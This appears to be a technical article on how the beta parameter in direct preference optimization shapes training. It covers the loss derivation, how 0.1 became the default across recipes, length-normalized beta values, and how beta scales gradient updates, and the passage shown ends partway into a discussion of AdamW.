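# How sensitive direct preference optimization is to its beta parameter

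## What does beta do in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. DPO has one parameter of its own, beta, a positive number that sets how the training loss weighs the model's departure from its starting point.

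Three years of use have not supported the claim, in the abstract of the 2023 DPO paper, that the method works without "significant hyperparameter tuning" (hyperparameters are the settings an engineer fixes before training starts). In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes over a grid of settings and found that the results depend strongly on beta and on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Their worst settings left a model worse than it was before DPO.

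DPO spread nonetheless. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, practitioners took until autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked, above all surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and 3, and Llama 3 Instruct then used DPO or one of its variants, and open recipes such as Olmo 3 still included it in late 2025. In more recent lecture notes, *Lecture 6*, Lambert rates DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one, since most large labs have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

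### Pairs, starting model and reference

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for the open-source training library TRL, gives the example prompt "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. In real pairs, the responses are whole answers, and a strong model now usually ranks them. Sometimes the responses aren't ranked at all. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 took the chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

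Before DPO, a model goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. Mahadik and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned on about 1.9 million example conversations and then ran DPO on about 259,000 pairs. DPO training starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model, against which the loss measures every change.

The older way to train a language model on preference pairs has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty on distance from the reference model limits how far the language model moves. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss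 on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't require training a reward model or generating text during training.

### From the penalty to the loss

Beta enters as the weight on that penalty. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π(y|x) for the probability that the model being trained gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability, and r(x, y) for the reward. The objective of RLHF is then to choose π so as to maximize

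average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the model's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat; one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

The derivation, which Lambert sets out line by line, goes like this. Put the penalty inside the average, divide by beta and flip the sign. The task is now to minimize the average of log(π / (π_ref × exp(r/beta))). The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and it would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses, Z(x), makes it one. What remains is a KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on π, and a KL divergence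 reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best possible model is

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every response the model could write. The trick in DPO is to avoid needing it. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + beta × log Z(x),

which means that a model and its reference together define a reward. Next comes an assumption about how people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the probability that the chosen response y_c beats the rejected response y_r is sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a probability. Both rewards contain the same beta × log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the trained model in place of the best one and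 taking the negative logarithm leaves the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × m), with

m = log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)).

Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. The log-ratio margin, m, measures in nats how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Multiplying m by beta gives the reward margin, which TRL logs during training as rewards/margins. The difference matters when comparing runs, because a logged reward margin of 1 means a log-ratio margin of 10 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 100 nats at 0.01.

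The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the chosen response need not become more likely. In a run Lambert shows on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, the margin widened while the probability of the chosen responses drifted down, and Hugging Face notes that DPO typically works by suppressing the rejected response. Beta can therefore constrain the model only through this difference on the training pairs. The rest of the model's behaviour changes with it, in ways the loss does not measure.

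### The textbook reading

Beta is usually explained through the formula for the optimal model. When two responses have rewards that differ by 1, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(1/beta), which is 2.7 at a beta of 1 and about 22,000 at 0.1. With the reward and the data held fixed, a larger beta therefore keeps the optimal model closer to the reference. Lambert gives the usual warning that at small beta the model can over-optimize, meaning that it fits the preference data past the point where the fit helps.

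At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0, the implied preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio margin for one pair to 10 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the reward margin is 1, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. At a beta of 0.01, the same model has a reward margin of 0.1, a preference probability of 0.52 and a loss of 0.64, only slightly below the starting loss.

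To express a preference probability of p, a model needs a margin of log(p / (1 − p)) / beta.

| Preference probability | Margin needed at beta 0.5 | At beta 0.1 | At beta 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.8 nats | 4 nats | 41 nats |
| 0.75 | 2.2 nats | 11 nats | 110 nats |
| 0.90 | 4.4 nats | 22 nats | 220 nats |
| 0.99 | 9.2 nats | 46 nats | 460 nats |

A margin of 22 nats changes the relative odds by a factor of more than three billion, but the change per token is small because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments in which models write. Shared evenly between a chosen and a rejected response of 200 tokens each, 22 nats is about 0.055 nats per token, which changes each token's probability by five or six per cent. The 220 nats required by a beta of 0.01 would be 0.55 per token, a factor of 1.7, which would make the model substantially different.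 Length-normalized DPO, a variant that divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, measures the margin per token, so its beta values are not comparable with those of ordinary DPO.

The textbook reading of beta is correct as a statement about the optimum. Lambert goes further and holds that beta explicitly sets the KL distance in DPO, because the gradient steps lead directly to the solution that beta defines. That seems too strong for real training runs. Most datasets label each pair only once, and the loss on such a pair has no minimum. It keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the margin grows, so where the model ends up also depends on conflicts between pairs and on when training stops. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that at a fixed learning rate the distance from the reference first rises and then falls as beta increases,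 because beta also scales the gradient.

The same paper refines the derivation to account for the amount of noise in people's choices, which the Bradley–Terry step above assumes is fixed. If the noise has scale s and the penalty in the RLHF objective has weight λ, then beta in the DPO loss equals λ / s. A beta of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a heavier penalty on data with noisy labels than on clean data, which is one reason not to expect a single value to suit every dataset.

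### Which way is up?

Papers and manuals describe the effect of raising beta in ways that look contradictory. Thinking Machines writes in its training service guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, that "Higher values are more conservative." The settings page for the EasyDeL training library, *dpo config*, states that higher values make training "focus more on preference matching". Hugging Face now defines beta as controlling "the strength of the preference signal". Mahadik and colleagues call beta a regularisation parameter in the abstract of one paper and the strength of the reference-adjusted preference signal in its introduction.

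These descriptions apply under different conditions. When the log-ratio margin is fixed, a larger beta strengthens the preference signal by giving each nat of margin more weight in the loss. When the preferences are fixed and the model is trained to the optimum, a larger beta strengthens regularization, because fewer nats are enough to fit the preferences and the model stays closer to the reference. In theory, then, a "stronger preference signal" does not mean that a model trained to the optimum will have moved further from the reference.

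The optimum and the result of training can differ greatly when beta is very small. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* states that "We ignore the reference model" as beta goes to 0, which is a fair description of the optimum because the penalty vanishes. But if beta is set to 0 in the loss, the loss is 0.69 for every pair whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing and stays exactly at the reference. Readers therefore need the numerical value to interpret a claim about "strong" or "weak" beta.

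### How the experiments score a model

Most experiments that vary beta judge the result by chat quality, and the judge is nearly always another language model. In AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to preferring the tested model's answer. Such judges favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise and 64.3% when it was prompted to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of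 how the model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. Length can therefore still affect comparisons between beta values when changing beta alters response length.

For MT-Bench, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including roleplay and mathematics (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). A judge either scores each answer or compares two answers. For Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically selected 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 real user queries (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*). The judge compares each answer with a strong baseline's answer in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the one shown first.

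Studies of beta need benchmarks that can tell similar models apart. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and found that the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 22.6% on MT-Bench. Two runs of one model that differ only in beta are likely to be closer together than most of those pairs, so a small gap on MT-Bench is weak evidence of a real difference.

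Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, combine many pairwise results into one number per model. A 100-point gap corresponds to a win probability of about 64%. In the model fitted by Mahadik and colleagues, a 295-point gap corresponds to 84.5%. Their ratings are based on votes from a judge model, while the public site Chatbot Arena uses votes from people.

Scores on the same benchmark may also come from comparisons with different models. On Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, Mahadik and colleagues compared each trained model with the SFT model it started from, whereas the original Arena-Hard used a version of GPT-4, so a score of 60% in one paper may not be equivalent to 60% in another. They also report normalized regret within a single grid, which is 0 for the best setting tested and 1 for the worst. This measure ranks the settings but doesn't show how large the gap between the best and worst was.

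Capability benchmarks don't need a judge because they are fixed tests whose answers a program can check. Examples are GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), IFEval (explicit instructions about format) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage). Their results can differ from chat scores. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that users strongly preferred tuned chat models to the base models they were built from, even when the two scored nearly the same on conventional benchmarks.

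## Why did 0.1 become the usual value, and why do some recipes use 0.01 or 5?

The usual value of 0.1 comes from a sentence in an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization*, where Rafailov and colleagues wrote that they used it unless they noted otherwise, with batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1e-6. They raised beta to 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts and kept the other settings. They gave no reason for either value. When discussing the summarization results, they added that they "did not meaningfully tune" beta, so DPO might perform better than their results showed.

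The paper's main comparison with PPO on human preference data also came from summarization. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. DPO used a beta of 0.5 for this result. The dialogue runs used 0.1 to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 conversations.

One experiment in the paper varied beta. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with one run each at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. To make preference pairs, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier, whose score also served as the true reward. Every 100 steps, they measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. They needed a wide range of beta values to trace how much reward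 DPO obtains at each level of divergence and compare that curve with PPO's. They did not say which of the four values was best, and a classifier's score on movie reviews would be weak grounds for choosing beta for a chat model.

### From the appendix to the software

The instructions in a public copy of the code for *Direct Preference Optimization* give 0.1 to 0.5 as "a good starting point" for beta. Those are also the two values in the paper's appendix. The example commands, which train Pythia models on the Anthropic dialogues, all use 0.1.

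Hugging Face made 0.1 the default in TRL. Its manual for version 0.9.4, from 2024, describes beta as "typically something in the range of 0.1 to 0.5" and gives no reason. In August 2026, 0.1 was still the DPO value in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of settings for reproducing published methods in TRL. A comment beside the number cites Appendix B of the DPO paper, where the value appears without explanation.

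Some people also use 0.1 only because it is TRL's default. TRL uses the same beta argument for many methods related to DPO, but their published values are often different. The *Paper Index* lists 0.05 for TR-DPO, 0.01 for NCA and BCO, and 0.001 for SPPO. A user who switches to one of these methods without changing beta trains at 2 to 100 times the published value. In version 0.9.4, anyone who accepted TRL's defaults for both beta and learning rate trained with the DPO paper's beta but fifty times the paper's learning rate.

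### Zephyr and its two values

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, applied DPO to Mistral 7B, a small open model. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF. They ran DPO with a learning rate of 5e-7, three epochs (passes through the data) and a beta of 0.1 "to control the deviation from the reference model". That is beta's purpose, not a reason to set it to 0.1. They compared different numbers of epochs and tested whether DPO works without SFT, but they mention only this one beta in their description of the DPO settings.

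Tunstall and colleagues may well have taken the value from TRL, the library they used for training, though they don't say where it came from. One of them, Leandro von Werra, is the first author in their citation for the library.

The Zephyr paper refers readers to Hugging Face's alignment handbook, a public collection of training recipes, for the full settings, but the handbook's configuration file for zephyr-7b-beta sets beta to 0.01, which differs from the paper's value. In *Question*, a discussion thread about a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the Zephyr recipe, the user eengad asked whether the run had used 0.1, "default in alignment handbook". The respondent replied that it had used 0.01 to follow the original recipe, linked to that line of the configuration file, and thought that a newer recipe had moved to 0.05.

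The Zephyr paper gives a beta of 0.1, but the published recipe for the same model uses 0.01. Neither the paper nor the thread explains the difference or shows which value produced the released model. The thread includes MT-Bench scores for the Gemma model, 4.22 before DPO and 4.35 after it, but these don't help to choose between the two values because the thread contains no run at 0.1.

### Tülu 2 and OLMo

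The next widely used recipe took its settings from the Zephyr paper. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, built Tülu 2, a family of chat models based on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained all three on UltraFeedback for three epochs, with Zephyr's learning rate and a beta of 0.1. Nathan Lambert co-wrote both papers, so he could also have brought the recipe from one team to the other.

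Ivison and colleagues were surprised that the settings carried over to larger models. On the original AlpacaEval, where the comparison model was an older GPT-3 variant, DPO raised the win rate as follows:

- from 73.9% to 85.1% at 7 billion parameters
- from 78.9% to 89.5% at 13 billion
- from 86.6% to 95.1% at 70 billion

This is the best early evidence for 0.1, because the value worked without adjustment on a model ten times Zephyr's size. But the experiment tested only one beta, so it can't show that 0.1 is better than 0.03 or 0.3. The 70-billion-parameter model also lost 17.8 points on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Ivison and colleagues suspected that their mostly English data caused the loss, and whether a different beta would have reduced it is unknown. Training that model took about seven days on a 512-core TPU machine, so it's understandable that they didn't repeat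 the run over a grid of values.

*OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first fully open language model, followed the Tülu 2 paper in using a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 5e-7 and three epochs for DPO. For SFT, the same team chose its settings through small pilot experiments.

### The default in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers kept 0.1 even though they thought beta mattered. *3D-Properties* (2024), a study of how DPO goes wrong, calls beta the most sensitive parameter in the algorithm, ahead of the learning rate, yet uses the original paper's default of 0.1. It describes its settings as the best of those explored, but gives no comparison of beta values alongside them.

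*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) used a beta of 0.1 for all its DPO experiments, with a learning rate of 5e-7 and two epochs, as part of what it calls the standard training pipeline. Holding these settings fixed is reasonable in a study about data, but it means the findings come from only one beta, and a dataset that looks worse at 0.1 might look better at another value.

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) at least gives an argument for 0.1 beyond its being the standard default. The paper's chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same content and differ mainly in style. It argues that a larger beta would hold the model too close to the reference to pick up the style, while a smaller one would risk over-optimization, which leaves 0.1 as "a conservative starting point". This is sensible, but it would support 0.05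 or 0.2 just as well, so the choice of 0.1 in particular rests on its being the default.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to checking the value. It calls beta the most relevant DPO hyperparameter and adds runs at 0.05 to see what more aggressive optimization does. These papers aren't a representative sample, so they show that the habit has survived but not how common it is.

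### What libraries and fine-tuning services offer

The software outside Hugging Face isn't independent support for 0.1, because its code draws on Hugging Face's TRL library. PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, the manual page for a loss function in the torchtune library, credits TRL's implementation. So does the code that Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, publishes for its customers, which also repeats TRL's sentence about the range of 0.1 to 0.5 word for word.

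Thinking Machines also gives advice on beta in the guide to its training service, Tinker, as does Anyscale in a 2024 guide to its fine-tuning tool, llmforge. ServiceNow documents the DPO settings for its training library, Fast-LLM, on a page titled *LanguageModelDPOLossConfig*.

| Software or service | Advice or default for beta |
|---|---|
| TRL (Hugging Face) | Default 0.1; usual range 0.1 to 0.5 in the 2024 manual |
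| torchtune (PyTorch) | Default 0.1 |
| Cerebras model code | Usual range 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Tinker (Thinking Machines) | Start at 0.1 and adjust to the dataset |
| llmforge (Anyscale) | 0.01 in the example; usual range 0 to 1 |
| Fast-LLM (ServiceNow) | Default 1.0 |

The first three rows share a lineage, so they count as one opinion. The last two show little agreement outside that lineage. A user who switched from Anyscale's example to Fast-LLM's default would raise beta a hundredfold without editing the setting.

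### Why 5 can be smaller than 0.1

In the ordinary DPO loss, a beta of 5 would be fifty times the usual value. Rafailov and colleagues used it once, in the movie-review experiment. The recent recipes with a beta of 5 use length-normalized DPO, where beta has a different unit. *Tulu 3* (2024), which trains Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, used this loss with a beta of 5. The Allen Institute, now called Ai2, has since made the length-normalized loss the default in its DPO training code.

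Write d_c and d_r for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and n_c and n_r for their lengths in tokens. The two losses for one pair are then

ordinary: −log sigmoid(beta × (d_c − d_r))

length-normalized: −log sigmoid(beta × (d_c / n_c − d_r / n_r)).

If both responses have n tokens, the factor 1/n can be pulled out, so the length-normalized loss is identical to the ordinary loss with a beta of beta / n. For two responses of 300 tokens, a length-normalized beta of 5 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary beta of 5/300, or about 0.017, a sixth of the usual value. A 90% preference then requires a log-ratio margin of about 132 nats, compared with 22 nats at an ordinary beta of 0.1. In this sense, Tülu 3 constrains the model less than Tülu 2 did, despite its larger beta.

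| Tokens in each response | Ordinary beta equivalent to a length-normalized 5 | Length-normalized beta equivalent to an ordinary 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.017 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 500 |

The conversion fails when the two lengths differ, because there is no common factor to take out. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200. The length-normalized loss multiplies the first log-ratio by 5/400 and the second by 5/200, so a nat of change in the shorter response counts twice as much. The ordinary and length-normalized margins can even have opposite signs. If training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 nats and that of the rejected response by 15, the ordinary margin is −5 nats, so the model has shifted toward the rejected response, and no positive beta changes that sign. Per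 token, however, the chosen response has lost 0.05 nats and the rejected one 0.075, so the length-normalized margin is positive.

The derivation of DPO also doesn't hold for length-normalized DPO when the two responses differ in length. The term beta × log Z(x) cancels only if both responses have the same multiplier, but with a beta of 5, responses of 400 and 200 tokens have multipliers of 5/400 and 5/200. Length-normalized DPO is therefore not an exact rewriting of the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, even if beta still restrains the model in a broadly similar way.

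Even if the two responses in every pair had equal lengths, no single ordinary beta would reproduce a length-normalized run, because length varies from pair to pair. A length-normalized beta of 5 acts like an ordinary beta of 0.25 on a pair of 20-token answers and 0.0025 on a pair of 2,000-token answers. A figure such as 0.017 describes only a typical pair.

Length may also help explain the DPO paper's unusual choice of 0.5 for Reddit summaries. These summaries are much shorter than most chat answers, so the same change per token adds up to a smaller log-ratio. For example, a beta of 0.5 for a 40-token summary and 0.1 for a 200-token chat answer both correspond to a length-normalized beta of 20. Rafailov and colleagues don't offer this explanation, so it is only a guess.

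*Olmo 3* (2025) kept the length-normalized loss and a beta of 5 for its three main DPO runs, which trained reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model that answers directly. The reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so their responses are often long. For a pair of 5,000-token responses, a beta of 5 is equivalent to an ordinary beta of 0.001. The team swept the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, having noticed that performance rises to a point that depends on the task and then falls, but kept all other settings fixed, including beta.

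The value of 5 is now spreading. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting which texts a model saw in training, ran DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for one epoch, with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 5. Copying the developers' value makes sense for a study that needs realistic training runs, but *WildTrace* describes the number only as "the DPO coefficient". A reader who used it in TRL's ordinary loss would, for 300-token responses, get an effective beta 300 times Olmo 3's.

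SimPO, a 2024 method that Ai2's documentation cites for its length normalization, typically uses a beta of 2 to 2.5. The same division gives 0.007 to 0.008 for two 300-token responses. The conversion captures only the scale, because SimPO has no reference model. A SimPO run at 2 therefore isn't equivalent to a DPO run at 0.007. SimPO directly compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, with a fixed target margin in favor of the chosen one, so its beta doesn't set a penalty on distance from a reference.

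### How much of the spread was evidence?

From the DPO paper through TRL, Zephyr and Tülu 2 to the first OLMo, nobody supported 0.1 with a published comparison of beta values on a chat model. Each team relied on the success of an earlier one. That was some evidence, and reusing a setting that had worked was reasonable in 2023, when a training run took a week on a large machine. But because the five recipes copied one another, they don't count as independent tests of 0.1, and the 0.01 in the handbook shows that the copying was also unreliable.

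Some later teams did compare values, but their results don't agree on which is best. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that 0.1 was the best of three values on one model and the worst of three on another. It trained both models on 5,000 pairs from Olmo's DPO data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and measured introspection as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points. With the SFT version of Olmo 3.1 32B, a beta of 0.01 gave 5.8, 0.1 gave 14.4 and 0.5 gave −0.3. With the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had not gone through SFT, 0.005 gave 4.6, 0.01 gave 3.2 and 0.1 gave −4.9. This measure is very different from chat quality, but a team that had tested only 0.1 on Gemma would have concluded that DPO does not help.

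Unlike the Gemma result, *Antislop* (2025) favors a higher beta. It trained Gemma 3 12B to avoid 1,000 overused words and phrases, at beta values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. Writing quality stayed within 1% of its starting level only at 1.0, where DPO suppressed just 74.7% of the banned items. At the lower values, including 0.1, quality fell markedly. This is probably because the preference pairs concern a single final token. With one-token responses, the ordinary and length-normalized losses are the same, and a 90% preference at a beta of 0.1 requires all 22 nats of margin to come from one token instead of a few hundred.

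## Why does changing beta also change the size of the updates?

Beta multiplies the log-ratio margin inside the DPO loss, so it also multiplies the derivative of that loss, which training uses to update the model's weights. Lowering beta to let a model move further from its reference may therefore also make each update smaller. How much this matters depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns derivatives into weight updates.

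### The derivative of the loss

The loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(beta × m), where m is the log-ratio margin. The derivative of −log sigmoid(z) is −sigmoid(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor of beta because z is beta × m. So

d(loss)/dm = −beta × sigmoid(−beta × m).

At the start of training, m is 0 and sigmoid(0) is 0.5, so the derivative is −beta/2 for every pair. Its size is 0.05 when beta is 0.1 and 0.005 when beta is 0.01.

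The model's weights affect the loss only through m, so the gradient for the weights is this derivative times the gradient of m. The gradient of m points in the direction that makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and for given weights it doesn't depend on beta. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al.) gives the full formula and concentrates on the sigmoid factor. The paper describes this factor as a weight that is larger for pairs the model ranks wrongly, and reports that a version without it can make a language model degenerate.

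Beta appears twice in the derivative. It multiplies the whole expression, so a larger beta scales up every update, but it also appears inside the sigmoid, where a larger beta makes a pair's contribution shrink at a smaller margin. The derivative falls to half its starting size at a margin of 1.1/beta, which is 11 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 110 nats at 0.01.

| Log-ratio margin | Size of derivative at beta 0.1 | At beta 0.01 |
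|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |
| 10 nats | 0.0269 | 0.0048 |
| 30 nats | 0.0047 | 0.0043 |
| 50 nats | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |
| 100 nats | below 0.00001 | 0.0027 |

At the start of training, a beta of 0.1 gives each pair's gradient ten times the weight that 0.01 does. The weights become equal when the policy's log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected responses is about 31 nats larger than the reference model's. Beyond that, the lower beta gives the pair more weight, because the pair has almost no effect on training at the higher beta.

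When the model has moved the wrong way on a pair, the pair's margin is negative. The sigmoid then lies between 0.5 and 1, so a larger beta always strengthens the update. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same double effect in the loss of SimPO, which uses no reference model. They argue that beta acts as a filter as well as a scale, since raising it strengthens updates on wrongly ordered pairs and removes well-separated pairs from training. In their example, a pair with a gap of 0.5 nats per token still contributes at a SimPO beta of 5 but hardly at all at 10.

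The loss on a single pair has no minimum, so its derivative never reaches zero, and the size of the updates helps determine how far the model gets before training stops. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, trace the lack of a minimum to the logistic loss, which DPO shares with ordinary binary classification.

### A sweep with plain SGD

In June 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warned that too small a beta gives a model "permission" to move far but almost no signal about which direction to move. Kruzhilov measured this effect by training LoRA weights on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter chat model, using 36,299 pairs from the human-labelled dataset HelpSteer3. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight by the learning rate times the gradient, with no further adjustment. Kruzhilov tested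 four beta values, each with five random seeds. Each run lasted six epochs, with batches of 24 pairs and a peak learning rate of 2e-4.

The first logged gradients were proportional to beta, as the formula predicts. Their average size divided by beta was the same to within about 2% for beta values from 0.0005 to 0.01.

Kruzhilov measured how far each model had moved from the reference by sampling eight responses to each of 256 validation prompts and estimating the KL divergence. The final values per token were 0.04 nats at a beta of 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The model trained at 0.0005 moved least, though it would have moved furthest if lowering beta only weakened the constraint. The model trained at 0.002 overtook the one at 0.01 only after the third epoch, which fits the idea that a lower beta makes updates weaker at first but keeps them going for longer.

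A denser grid of beta values with the same setup showed that divergence from the reference model peaked at about 1 nat per token, at a beta between 0.0025 and 0.003. At a beta of 0.075, the divergence had fallen to 0.07. Models trained in this setup with the usual beta of 0.1 therefore stay much closer to the reference than those at the peak, although a higher learning rate would have moved them further. These measurements track distance from the reference, not quality, so they don't show which beta is best.

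### A threshold model of where training stops

Kruzhilov explains the rise and fall with a simple model of one pair. Suppose that training on the pair effectively stops once the size of the derivative falls below some tolerance, tau. This one number stands for everything that ends progress in practice: noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. The stopping point satisfies

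beta × sigmoid(−beta × m) = tau.

Since sigmoid(−z) is 1 / (1 + exp(z)), this becomes 1 + exp(beta × m) = beta / tau, and solving for the margin gives

m_stop = log(beta / tau − 1) / beta.

The derivative is largest at the start, where it is beta/2. If beta is at most 2 × tau, the derivative starts at or below the tolerance and the model predicts no movement. Above that point, the margin first rises with beta because the updates start larger, so the pair moves further before they fall to the tolerance. The margin then falls because it is a logarithm divided by beta, and the logarithm grows more slowly than beta.

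The peak of m_stop is where its slope is zero. With v = beta / tau − 1, this condition becomes log v = 1 + 1/v, whose solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at a beta of about 4.6 × tau.

Kruzhilov estimated tau from the HelpSteer3 sweep in two ways, getting 0.00060 from the position of the peak and 0.00064 from fitting the shape of the whole curve. With tau at 0.0006, the formula predicts no movement up to a beta of 0.0012. The predicted margin then peaks at about 464 nats at a beta of 0.00276, and falls to 275 nats at 0.01 and 51 nats at 0.1.

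The next table compares the formula with measurements on the 1,920 validation pairs, taken at the epoch where each run separated those pairs best.

| Beta | Predicted margin, tau = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 nats | 16 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 0.001 | 0 nats | 28 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 0.0015 | 270 nats | 73 nats | 0.61 nats |
| 0.0025 | 461 nats | 152 nats | 1.00 nats |
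| 0.01 | 275 nats | 75 nats | 0.54 nats |
| 0.02 | 174 nats | 45 nats | 0.29 nats |
| 0.075 | 64 nats | 22 nats | 0.07 nats |
| 0.3 | 21 nats | 12 nats | 0.01 nats |

The formula predicts the shape of the curve correctly but overestimates its height. Over most of the range above the predicted dead zone, the measured mean is between a quarter and a third of the prediction, and Kruzhilov's fit uses a free scale factor of about 0.35 to match the two. Some gap is expected, because the formula describes a single pair and the mean covers pairs of very different difficulty. At a beta of 0.0025, half the pairs had margins below 87 nats, while 5% had margins above about 708. Those top pairs exceed the formula's ceiling of 461 nats, probably because training on one pair also changes the margins of others.

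The formula predicts no movement at a beta of 0.001, but the model moved 0.35 nats per token there, more than it did at 0.02. "Slow training region" would therefore be a safer name than "dead zone". Both estimates of tau also come from the sweep they are meant to explain, so their agreement shows that the formula describes the curve consistently but doesn't show that it could have predicted the curve.

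The value of tau depends on the training setup. In Kruzhilov's derivation it is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate should halve tau, move the peak to half the beta and double its height. Tau also depends on how strongly a change in the weights moves the margin, which the derivation treats as constant but which can grow during training. In SGD runs with the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on Anthropic's dialogue data, gradients at small beta rose sharply late in training and made up for part of their slow start. The evidence so far covers four models, none with more than four billion parameters and all trained with LoRA, so the peak at 0.00276 may not hold for full fine-tuning of a larger model.

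### Why AdamW hides most of the scaling

Most DPO recipes don't use plain SGD. They use AdamW, a version of the optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each step is then

learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + epsilon),

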